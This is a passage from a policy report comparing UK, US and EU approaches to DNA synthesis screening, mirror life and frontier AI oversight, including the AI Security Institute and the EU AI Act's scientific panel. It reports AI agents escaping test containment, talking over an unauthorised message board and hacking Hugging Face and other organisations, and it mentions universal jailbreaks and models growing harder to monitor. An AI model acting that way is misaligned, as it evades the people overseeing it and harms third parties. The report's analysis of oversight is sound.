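The UK followed the US example of 2010 and 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published voluntary guidance in October 2024. A year earlier, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, had run a workshop for the department on the obstacles to screening. *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* links the risk to wider access to synthetic DNA and to advances in AI. Under the guidance, suppliers should verify the customer for every order, ask regular customers to update their details every 18 months, and keep records of sensitive orders for at least three years. The guidance carries no penalties, although separate laws control some dangerous organisms and toxins.

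The government has since been gathering evidence. DSIT and RAND Europe surveyed suppliers and users to find out how many had adopted screening and what prevented the others from doing so. In December 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published a cost-benefit analysis of screening in the UK, and DSIT invited it to present the results the following month. A member of the House of Lords asked what the government thought of the analysis. The science minister, Patrick Vallance, confirmed that the meeting had taken place and described the guidance as voluntary (Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*, 2026). The department is clearly paying attention to the experts, but Mehta and Hopkins's October 2026 article still lists the UK's scheme as voluntary guidance and mentions no plan to make it law.

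The EU intends to go straight to regulation. The Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed on 16 December 2025, would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU to screen orders for dangerous sequences and check its customers. It would also cover benchtop DNA synthesis machines. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk and could fine companies up to 5 per cent of their annual global revenue. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, a law firm's summary, adds that an advisory group would monitor new risks, including those from AI models used in biology.

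The European Commission justifies an EU-wide law mainly on the grounds that national rules differ or do not exist. Suppliers therefore face extra costs and unequal competition, and American manufacturers likewise complain about rivals that skip the checks. The Commission did not carry out the full impact assessment that normally precedes a proposal of this size. Baker McKenzie's *EU Biotech Act Unveiled* (2025) reports that it cited "political urgency" and published a staff working document instead, and that some stakeholders thought the process rushed. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* provides part of the missing analysis by comparing voluntary guidance, conditions on research funding and mandatory regulation. These are roughly the approaches that the UK, the US and the EU, respectively, have chosen.

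| | US policy, November 2026 | UK guidance, October 2024 | EU Biotech Act, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life sciences funding and their suppliers | Nobody; it advises all UK users and suppliers | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU |
| Sanction | Loss of funding; up to five years' ineligibility; fraud claims | None | Up to 5% of annual global revenue |
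| Status | In full force from October 2027 | In use | Adoption expected in 2027 |

The EU could therefore adopt a general duty before the US, although it started much later. The Parliament and member states may still weaken the proposal, and companies will need time to comply after adoption.

Each of these rules could also affect suppliers abroad. The US buys about 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, and Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US requirements could influence roughly half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to keep their American customers. That estimate assumes a rule for the whole US market, whereas the present policy gives foreign companies a reason to screen only if they sell to federally funded laboratories. China has no national screening guidance, though its largest suppliers, including BGI, have joined the industry consortium and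 say they screen.

### A flaw that Microsoft researchers found

While governments were deciding who should screen, Microsoft researchers found a weakness in the screening software. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues described it in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025). Starting in 2023, they had used AI to redesign proteins of concern and tested whether several screening programs would recognise the new versions. The programs missed many of them. The team did not make any of the proteins, so it did not establish how many would have been harmful.

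The researchers handled the discovery as security specialists handle a serious software flaw. They told the US government and the makers of the screening programs in confidence, worked with the makers on a fix, and published only after updates were available. They left the most sensitive data out of the article, and a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, decides which researchers may see it. The updated programs caught on average about 97 per cent of the designs that the team considered most likely to still work. That is a large improvement, but the programs still miss some of these designs, and could miss more as design tools improve.

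The repair took months, while the US government had taken 13 years to revise its guidance. A small group of people who knew one another could find the flaw, judge its seriousness and fix it without asking for new powers. But they could not force suppliers to install the update, or force those that did no screening to start. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion article in The Scientist, therefore calls for both mandatory participation and better technology.

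It is hard to show that the study changed any rule. The EU's proposed advisory group and NIST's new duty to test screening systems both came after publication and would help with such flaws. But Biden's order had already called for stress tests in 2023, and Trump had ordered the new policy five months before the study appeared. NTI is still asking Congress to authorise NIST to test screening systems against AI-designed sequences.

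### Mirror life

Scientists warned about synthetic DNA when companies were already selling it, but they warned about mirror life before anyone could make it. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and life on Earth uses only one form of each main type. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the *Science* paper *Confronting risks of mirror life* that such an organism might escape both the immune defences of people, animals and plants and the predators that normally keep bacteria in check. They thought creating one was at least a decade away and would need major advances.

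Some of the signatories had hoped to build mirror cells. The group recommended that nobody make mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that it was safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts. A technical report of about 300 pages set out their reasoning, so the warning came with an assessment of the risk. The evidence is theoretical because the only direct test would be to make the organism.

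International discussion began quickly. In 2025 scientists and policy specialists met in Paris and Manchester to consider where research should stop, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. The recommendation does not bind governments or laboratories. A ban would cause little disruption at this stage, because no company sells mirror organisms and few researchers would have to give up their work. Deciding what the ban should cover would be harder. Chemists already make individual mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the 38 scientists did not want to stop that research. Any binding rule would have to specify when work on such molecules becomes work towards a living cell.

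## The UK: the AI Security Institute and the absence of a frontier AI law

The UK government began studying the dangers of frontier AI before most of them had appeared, much as the 38 scientists did with mirror life. It then founded an institute to measure them, whose staff have tested some of the most capable models before release. But more than three years after the first official papers, no UK law places safety duties specifically on the companies that build frontier models.

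### From the 2023 papers to a promised law

In October 2023 the Government Office for Science published *Future Risks of Frontier AI*. The paper identified five uncertainties: how capable AI would become, who would control it, how well safety measures would work, how widely people would use it and how well countries would cooperate. It combined different answers to these into five scenarios for 2030. In one, anyone can download highly capable but unpredictable models. In another, AI disappoints its investors and changes fairly little. The paper noted that many experts thought AI very unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, but found too little evidence to rule it out. It gave delegates background for an international summit and did not propose a law.

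At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration on AI along with the EU, according to tomsmilton in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, also announced the AI Safety Institute, whose job was to give the government a fuller understanding of AI. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a Downing Street meeting earlier that year, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak that the pace of development surprised even them. A week before the summit, Sunak had said in a speech that the UK would not rush to regulate, because the government could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand.

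Labour, then in opposition, went further. Its 2024 election manifesto, quoted in Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new Labour government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim in weaker terms but did not announce a bill. Neither Keir Starmer's government nor that of Andy Burnham, who succeeded him as prime minister in 2026, has introduced one.

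In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers wanted its staff to focus on threats such as cyberattacks, weapons and serious crime, and to leave bias and free speech to others. Loss of control remained part of its work. In a letter to Parliament about the institute, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

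### How the institute's findings travel

A company that agrees to a test lets the institute's staff use a model before the public can. The staff look for dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards, then report privately to the company, which can fix the problems before release. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with early access to Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most capable models (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

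Some private reports probably do lead to improvements. The institute's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", ways of phrasing requests that defeat a model's safeguards across a range of harmful questions, and they have found one in every system they tested. But in tests on biological misuse, the time they needed rose from about ten minutes for one model to more than seven hours for another released six months later. The institute published these figures in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. They show that at least one developer's safeguards improved a great deal, but not how much outside testing contributed.

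Ministers and security agencies receive findings more directly, because the institute is part of the government. In April 2026 it evaluated Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). The same month, two ministers warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that new models were becoming capable of work that used to require rare expertise, such as finding flaws in software. Business leaders therefore received a warning within weeks of the test, but the letter was advice and did not require them to act.

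Parliament has had more trouble getting information. The Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute in July 2026. On 7 September it complained to the institute's director that nobody had confirmed the request until that week (Business and Trade Committee, 2026). The delay matters because a select committee can question officials in public about unwelcome findings that ministers could otherwise keep to themselves.

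### What the institute has measured

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises for the public what the institute has learned from testing many models over time. Some of its clearest figures are for cyber tasks, which are exercises in attacking and defending computer systems, graded by the skill a person would need. Models completed just over 10 per cent of the apprentice-level tasks on average in early 2024 and about half by late 2025. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could do tasks normally requiring more than ten years' experience.

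The testers also estimate how long each task would take a skilled person, and track the length of the tasks that models can complete without help. In the December 2025 report, that length was doubling about every eight months, but the institute has since estimated a doubling time of roughly half that. If Parliament took two years to pass a law, models could by then handle tasks eight times as long if the length doubled every eight months, or 64 times as long if it doubled every four. No one knows whether either rate will last, but a law that names particular abilities could be out of date before it takes effect.

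The AI Security Institute has published a newer measurement on its website of how quickly these abilities spread. Some developers publish a model's "weights", the numbers that determine how it works, so that anyone can run or alter a copy. In the institute's cyber tests, two recent such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a pre-release test shows that a closed model can do something dangerous, the government may have only about half a year before people can download a model with a similar ability, which its developer cannot then withdraw.

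The *Frontier AI Trends Report* makes no policy recommendations, which protects the institute's reputation as a neutral source of facts. But this also leaves ministers with nothing to accept or refuse. They had to answer the Regulatory Horizons Council point by point, whereas they can welcome this report's findings without saying what they will do about them.

### Calls for a law in autumn 2026

Shortly before the change of prime minister, Manthorpe wrote in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not an early priority for Burnham. An incident in July 2026 made the subject harder to ignore. Several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped the limits of a test. They communicated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee,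 recounted the incident in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. She asked what duty companies had to report such incidents and whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough.

On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) set out problems with existing protections before, during and after the use of AI systems. The committee, whose members come from both Houses, called for a new law and an oversight body with real powers over the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Its chair, Alex Sobel, also wanted to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the ban, but the government replied that a ban was not the right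 approach (Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

That refusal was a decision, but the government was less clear about regulation in general. Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, on 23 September that ministers were "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes a package of defences that Narayan announced on 12 October. The most developed part was a programme to protect the government's own computers. In two pilots, officials had used frontier AI to find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities, and the government would now extend the programme. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises on cyber defence, would work with the institute on how to respond when an AI agent causes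 a serious incident.

The legal measures were much less definite. The government would "explore" strengthening a cyber security bill already before Parliament to cover the risk of AI systems escaping human control. It would also "look at" how operators could identify and report near misses. Narayan told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but had no legal power to stop them from doing so.

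Byrne's committee began hearings the next day. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and MPs immediately put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The institute and senior officials answered questions last (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)).

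### The ten gaps in "Guardrails for growth"

On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the first report from the inquiry. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the institute as an internationally recognised centre of expertise, then lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. The MPs, who come from three parties, want safety without harming the economy. They argue that businesses and the public will adopt AI only if they trust it, and that escaped agents and bypassed safeguards have damaged that trust.

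Three of the gaps especially affect whether a warning leads to action. First, no statute entitles the institute to access a model. Second, a company whose agent breaks out of a test has no general duty to report the incident to the UK government, so officials may learn of it from the press or not at all. Third, the institute has no power to restrict or halt a model, so the developer makes the final decision even if the institute considers the model unsafe.

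These powers would be much less useful separately. Officials who could halt models but not test them would rarely have grounds to halt one, and a government that learned of a serious incident but could not halt the model might only be able to ask the company to be careful.

One of the other seven gaps is that the government has not defined which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable, so testers have no official standard to apply. Companies do not have to produce evidence of safety before release or have their safety claims independently verified. Controls are insufficient on models still in training or used only inside the company, where the escape in July began. The MPs also want stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, such as the publication of weights. Finally, the UK lacks adequate redress for people harmed by AI and adequate protection for employees who raise concerns.

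The committee did not think one statute would be enough, so it proposed combining five approaches: targeted rules for known risks, a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. A general duty would help the law keep up with changes in AI because it would not have to list every dangerous ability in advance. But companies would be less sure what the law required until a regulator or court had decided some cases.

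A select committee cannot make ministers adopt its recommendations. By convention the government replies within two months, so a reply is due by mid-January 2027.

### The letter of 29 November and the reply

Eleven days after the committee's report, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), sent Burnham a four-page letter. The government published it on 30 November as correspondence from the AI Security Institute (2026). That day Burnham read two passages from it aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of select committee chairs who question the prime minister. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange.

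In the first passage the directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far this would go, and whether AI might eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. In the second they concluded, again stating their uncertainty, that if nothing changed, AI might improve faster than people's means of supervising and controlling it, and that serious harm could follow.

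The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, explains the reasoning. AI agents already write and run code, repair research systems and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. More capable AI can do more research, which can produce still more capable AI. Specialists call this process recursive self-improvement if no human takes part. Progress could speed up or slow down. If it sped up, developers might build AI with abilities useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons before anyone had measured those abilities or tested safeguards.

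Burnham answered within a day. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the prime minister will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would rest on four principles: humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public and be kept from people who would misuse it. The institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

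The government also pointed to the Budget, which had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It also cited the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would impose tougher rules on essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend those rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. These organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours or risk fines.

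The letter was only one cause of all this, and it gave an official assessment to a prime minister who was already preparing to act. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the date on the letter. He told the MPs that the change in approach came from those conversations and from other leaders as well as from the institute. A recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, added urgency. Investigators had not finished their work, but the attack's speed suggested that the attackers had used AI. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

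The table shows whom the main responses bound as of early December 2026.

| Response | What it does | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| October defence package | Extends cyber pilots; explores new reporting rules | Nobody outside government |
| AI Cabinet committee | Brings ministers together under the prime minister | Nobody outside government |
| Manchester Compact | Would commit countries to four principles | Nobody; countries have yet to agree it |
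| £500 million in the Budget | Pays for testing and cyber defences | Nobody outside government |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Would set security and reporting duties, with fines | If passed, essential services, data centres and IT managers |

The bill is the only one of these likely to produce a binding rule soon, and it mainly covers organisations that attackers might target. A hospital would have to report a serious attack by an AI agent, but the bill's main provisions would not require the developer to report the agent's escape. The attack that Burnham cited was on a government department, but the government has promised only to review whether the new rules should cover its own services.

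### AI-generated images of child abuse

In the same month as the Government Office for Science's paper, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds online images of child sexual abuse and works to have them removed, issued its own warning. Its analysts had found 20,254 AI-generated images posted to a single dark-web forum in one month. They examined the 11,108 most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke UK law. Most of those were realistic enough for the law to treat them like photographs.

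UK law already banned the images themselves. A 1978 act covered indecent photographs of children, and Parliament later extended it to realistic fakes. A 2009 act covered drawings and other non-photographic images. But offenders were adapting image generators to produce abuse material, and possessing or sharing such a program was not in itself a crime.

In February 2025 the government announced an offence to close that gap and put it in the Crime and Policing Bill. The offence covers making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to generate these images, and carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Later that year ministers added a power to authorise developers and child protection bodies to test whether a model could produce such material. Without that power, a well-meaning tester who got a model to produce an illegal image might have committed a crime. The bill received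 royal assent in April 2026, two and a half years after the IWF's report, though the offence can protect people only once ministers have brought it into force and the police have the means to investigate it.

Both warnings were public in October 2023, but the IWF's was much easier to turn into law. Its analysts could count images that already existed, while the Government Office for Science was describing possible futures. Almost nobody defends the conduct the IWF described. Drafters could add an offence to a large criminal justice bill, and existing police forces and courts could enforce it. Ministers also did not need the offenders to share their tools or invest in the UK, as they did with AI companies.

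The law is also narrow, covering tools made or adapted for abuse but not general-purpose models that could be misused in the same way. The testing power permits checks but does not require developers to carry them out. Parliament acted fairly quickly on one proven misuse of AI, but did not settle what duties developers of general-purpose models have to the public before release.

### Trust and compulsion

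Supporters of the voluntary system can point out that the institute was among the first outside bodies to test several leading models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, often set up with British help. Developers may also show a trusted adviser more than a law could reliably make them disclose. A company can lend engineers to explain a puzzling result, or give testers a version of a model without its usual safeguards. If the testers could fine the company for what they found, its lawyers might insist on handing over only what the law required. Enforcement powers could also make recruitment harder, since the institute competes for researchers who may prefer technical work to compliance.

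This system is weak because a company can change its mind. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and MPs raised this with Burnham in the Commons (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). On 12 October the government said that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government. Persuasion can thus restore access, but a developer could also refuse a test when it would be most inconvenient, which may be when the public most needs one. Byrne gave Burnham another example of the limits of goodwill, saying that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report.

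Close ties to AI companies can also create conflicts of interest. In the September letter, Onwurah called it a clear conflict of interest that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, planned to remain chair of a public research funding agency after accepting a senior role at Anthropic. The agency is separate from the institute, but the case shows that the people who advise the government on AI and those who work for AI developers come from the same small group.

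Parliament could reduce the conflict between trust and compulsion by giving the legal powers to another body. The institute would continue to test models and advise, while a separate regulator demanded access, received incident reports and imposed penalties. The oversight body proposed by the Joint Committee on Human Rights would fit this arrangement. Companies would still wonder whether the institute passed its findings to the regulator, so the law would have to state when it must do so. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute could instead reduce its dependence on frontier developers by proving its value beyond its relationships with them. It can already test models with published weights without anyone's permission, but by its own cyber figures those models are several months behind the best closed ones.

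Legal power would not guarantee access either. As the business committee acknowledges, most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the US or China, outside the UK's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but that would give the UK little control over models that companies use only in their own laboratories. The US government can also block access. Manthorpe describes the alarm abroad when the Trump administration cut off access to Fable, a decision no British law could have reversed.

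Ministers want international agreement on safeguards before they introduce a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The best argument for this order is that common rules would reach developers that Parliament cannot, and would give developers less reason to avoid the UK. But Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that the plan needs the US and China to agree. If either refuses while the government is still waiting, the UK will have no treaty and no dedicated AI law.

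MPs on the business committee are collecting evidence on a global convention while also asking for domestic measures in the short and medium term. Ritchie adds that Labour's manifesto relied heavily on what AI might do in future, and that the case for a law is now stronger because Mythos has since found thousands of new security vulnerabilities. Burnham also told the Liaison Committee that people at leading laboratories had said intervention was needed. That makes it harder to argue that any legal duty would drive the laboratories away, although those people may have had international rules in mind.

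The argument for waiting is stronger for some powers than for others. Halting a model could provoke a serious dispute with a foreign developer or its government, so there is a case for seeking allies before using that power. A duty to report dangerous incidents affecting people in the UK would be much less disruptive. It would not require companies to hand over unreleased models, and Burnham's principles already call for rapid reporting. Parliament could impose this duty while negotiations on the compact continued, and officials would no longer depend on a company's goodwill to learn that one of its systems had escaped.

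## The EU: the AI Act and the power to raise an alert

The EU already has much of the law that British MPs are asking for. Its AI Act places duties on the developers of general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission can fine a company that breaks them. A panel of independent scientists can also send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal, reasoned warning about a particular model. The first draft of the law contained none of these provisions.

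### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law about the uses of AI. The draft banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as ranking job applicants. A model that people could use for almost anything fitted neither category, so its developer had no specific duties. A firm that built a recruitment tool on another company's language model would have to show that the tool met the requirements, even though only the other company knew how the model worked.

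National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, noticed this gap before ChatGPT existed. Council drafts had mentioned general-purpose systems since late 2021. The Council's position, adopted on 6 December 2022, extended some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses. But it left the details to a later Commission act, and a developer could avoid the requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in the instructions. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six days earlier, too late to affect the text.

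The European Parliament settled its position on 14 June 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous. MEPs wanted the developers of "foundation models" to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights and democracy, to involve independent experts and to register their models. In November France, Germany and Italy objected that binding rules for models would hold back European developers, and proposed codes of conduct instead. On 9 December negotiators reached a compromise that would require every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, but only the developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks to society. The Parliament and the Council signed the Act on 13 June 2024, according to European Sources Online, a database on EU affairs.

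The Council's text shows that EU governments were already working on how to cover large language models before ChatGPT's launch. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, simplifies a little by placing the decision to cover them after the launch. ChatGPT was the focusing event that turned a loose provision into real duties, and legislators could respond within about a year because they already had a bill to amend. But the duties did not take effect until August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and the Commission could not punish breaches until a year later.

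EU advisers had studied AI for years before the Commission proposed the Act. In 2018 the European Group on Ethics, which advises the Commission, called for a common ethical and legal framework. The Commission then appointed 52 experts, whose 2019 guidelines listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight and technical robustness. In its proposal for the Act, the Commission said it had derived the requirements for high-risk systems from those guidelines.

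The same is much harder to show for general-purpose models. The 2019 guidelines dealt with how organisations build and use AI systems, and did not propose separate duties for the developers of underlying models. In 2020 an overview for the Parliament's STOA panel treated more general forms of AI as speculative. One early request to cover general-purpose systems came in 2021 from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. The Act's preamble refers to the 2019 guidelines but does not credit any foresight study with the rules on models.

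### Which models carry systemic risk

Under the Act, a general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Its developer must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk that arises from the capabilities of the most powerful models, can spread on a large scale and significantly affects the EU market. That effect may come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

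*Article 51* sets out two ways a model can enter the stricter category. It may have "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if the developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train it. Or the European Commission may decide that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria such as its size, training data and number of registered users.

The threshold is ten trillion trillion (10<sup>25</sup>) operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need 6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion, or 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, operations, just over the threshold. Halving the parameters would reduce the total to 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is below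 it.

Training compute is easy to count but is only a proxy for danger. A developer whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's capabilities don't pose one, according to the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025). The threshold can also miss a capable model, as Bengio and colleagues warned. The Commission can partly solve that problem by designating models below the threshold, but only if someone notices them.

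The developer of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice that describes how to comply, and the Commission endorsed it in 2025. Bertuzzi reports that most leading Western developers signed the code, but Meta did not.

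### The scientific panel

Article 68 of the Act created the panel, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how it works. The panel can have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must come from the EU or the European Free Trade Association, which includes Norway and Iceland. Members must publish their interests and cannot work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

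The Commission invited applications for the panel in June 2025 but did not appoint its 60 experts until 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). By then, the duties on developers had been in effect for ten months, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to start two months later. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on extreme technological risks, chairs the panel.

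The panel advises on how to test and classify models, and may prepare an alert at any time without a request. But it depends on the Commission, the institution it is supposed to warn. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, jointly provide its secretariat. The regulation also provides for paying members for tasks that the AI Office has requested, but not for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. Members may therefore have to do a good deal of unpaid work to prepare an alert that nobody in the Commission wants.

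### An alert from start to finish

To illustrate the procedure, suppose a company called Larch sells a model, Heron, throughout the EU. Larch trained it with 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so the law does not presume that Heron carries systemic risk. In January, a member of the panel reads that outside researchers have used Heron to take control of a simulated water-treatment plant, and that utilities in several EU countries use the same control software as the simulated plant.

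Under *Article 90*, the panel "may" send an alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Heron might satisfy both grounds. Requiring only a reasoned suspicion is sensible because the developer usually holds the proof. But the panel doesn't have to send an alert, even when it has grounds for one.

The member wants to see Larch's own test results, but the panel cannot demand them directly. A rapporteur, a member whom officials have put in charge of a task, can ask the AI Office to have the Commission request them. At least a third of the panel, 20 of its 60 members, must support this. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. It may refuse, for instance to protect trade secrets, but must give reasons.

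The alert must name a contact at Larch, describe the facts, explain the panel's concern and include any other information the panel considers relevant. A simple majority of all members, not just those who vote, must support it. With 60 members that means 31, so an alert with 30 votes in favour, five against and 25 people absent would fail. The panel's rules may make the majority easier to reach through a "silence procedure", in which members who do not object by a deadline typically count as agreeing.

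Suppose 36 members support the alert and the panel sends it through a secure online system on 2 March. The AI Office has two weeks, until 16 March, to decide whether to use its powers. If it asks for more information, the two weeks run from the day it receives the answer. If the panel replied on 20 March, the new deadline would be 3 April.

The AI Office must tell the AI Board, which represents the member states, before taking any measures, but it does not need the Board's consent. If the Office decides not to act, it must close the alert. The regulation does not require the Office to explain that decision, although it does require reasons for refusing the panel's request for information. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, but the regulation's list of documents to publish does not mention alerts by name. The Office could therefore dismiss a warning about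 Heron without the public learning that the panel had sent one.

If officials do act, they have several options:

- They may demand documents and information from Larch.
- They may evaluate Heron themselves or appoint independent experts to do it.
- They may designate Heron as a model with systemic risk, which would give Larch the stricter duties.
- If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, they may request measures to reduce the risk.
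- Where necessary and appropriate, they may request that Larch restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Larch could be fined if it refused either of the last two requests. Article 93, as published by the European Commission, also allows the AI Office to hold a "structured dialogue" with a company before it requests anything. If Larch offered to fix the problem, the Commission could make that promise binding and end the case. Otherwise it may impose a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit is therefore €60 million for a company with a turnover of €2 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million.

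The law therefore requires officials to evaluate an alert and reach a decision, but every power they might use is optional. Recital 163, in the law's preamble, uses stronger language, describing alerts as warnings that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". Courts can use a recital to help interpret the law, but a recital cannot make an optional power mandatory.

There is a good argument for this discretion. The panel's members are unelected, they may be wrong, and a rule that forced the Commission to act on every alert would make the panel more hesitant to send one. But officials should still have to give reasons when they close an alert. A short written explanation, with trade secrets removed, would take the AI Office little effort and would show whether officials had found a flaw in the warning or had been too busy to look into it.

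### The first requests to developers

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Officials can question company staff as well as examine records and models, and the Commission has opened confidential channels for employees and users to report violations, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). The unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

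These officials had two serious cases almost immediately. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and broken into the systems of three organisations. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

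Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

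The panel then helped write questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what they had changed in their risk assessments and security as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

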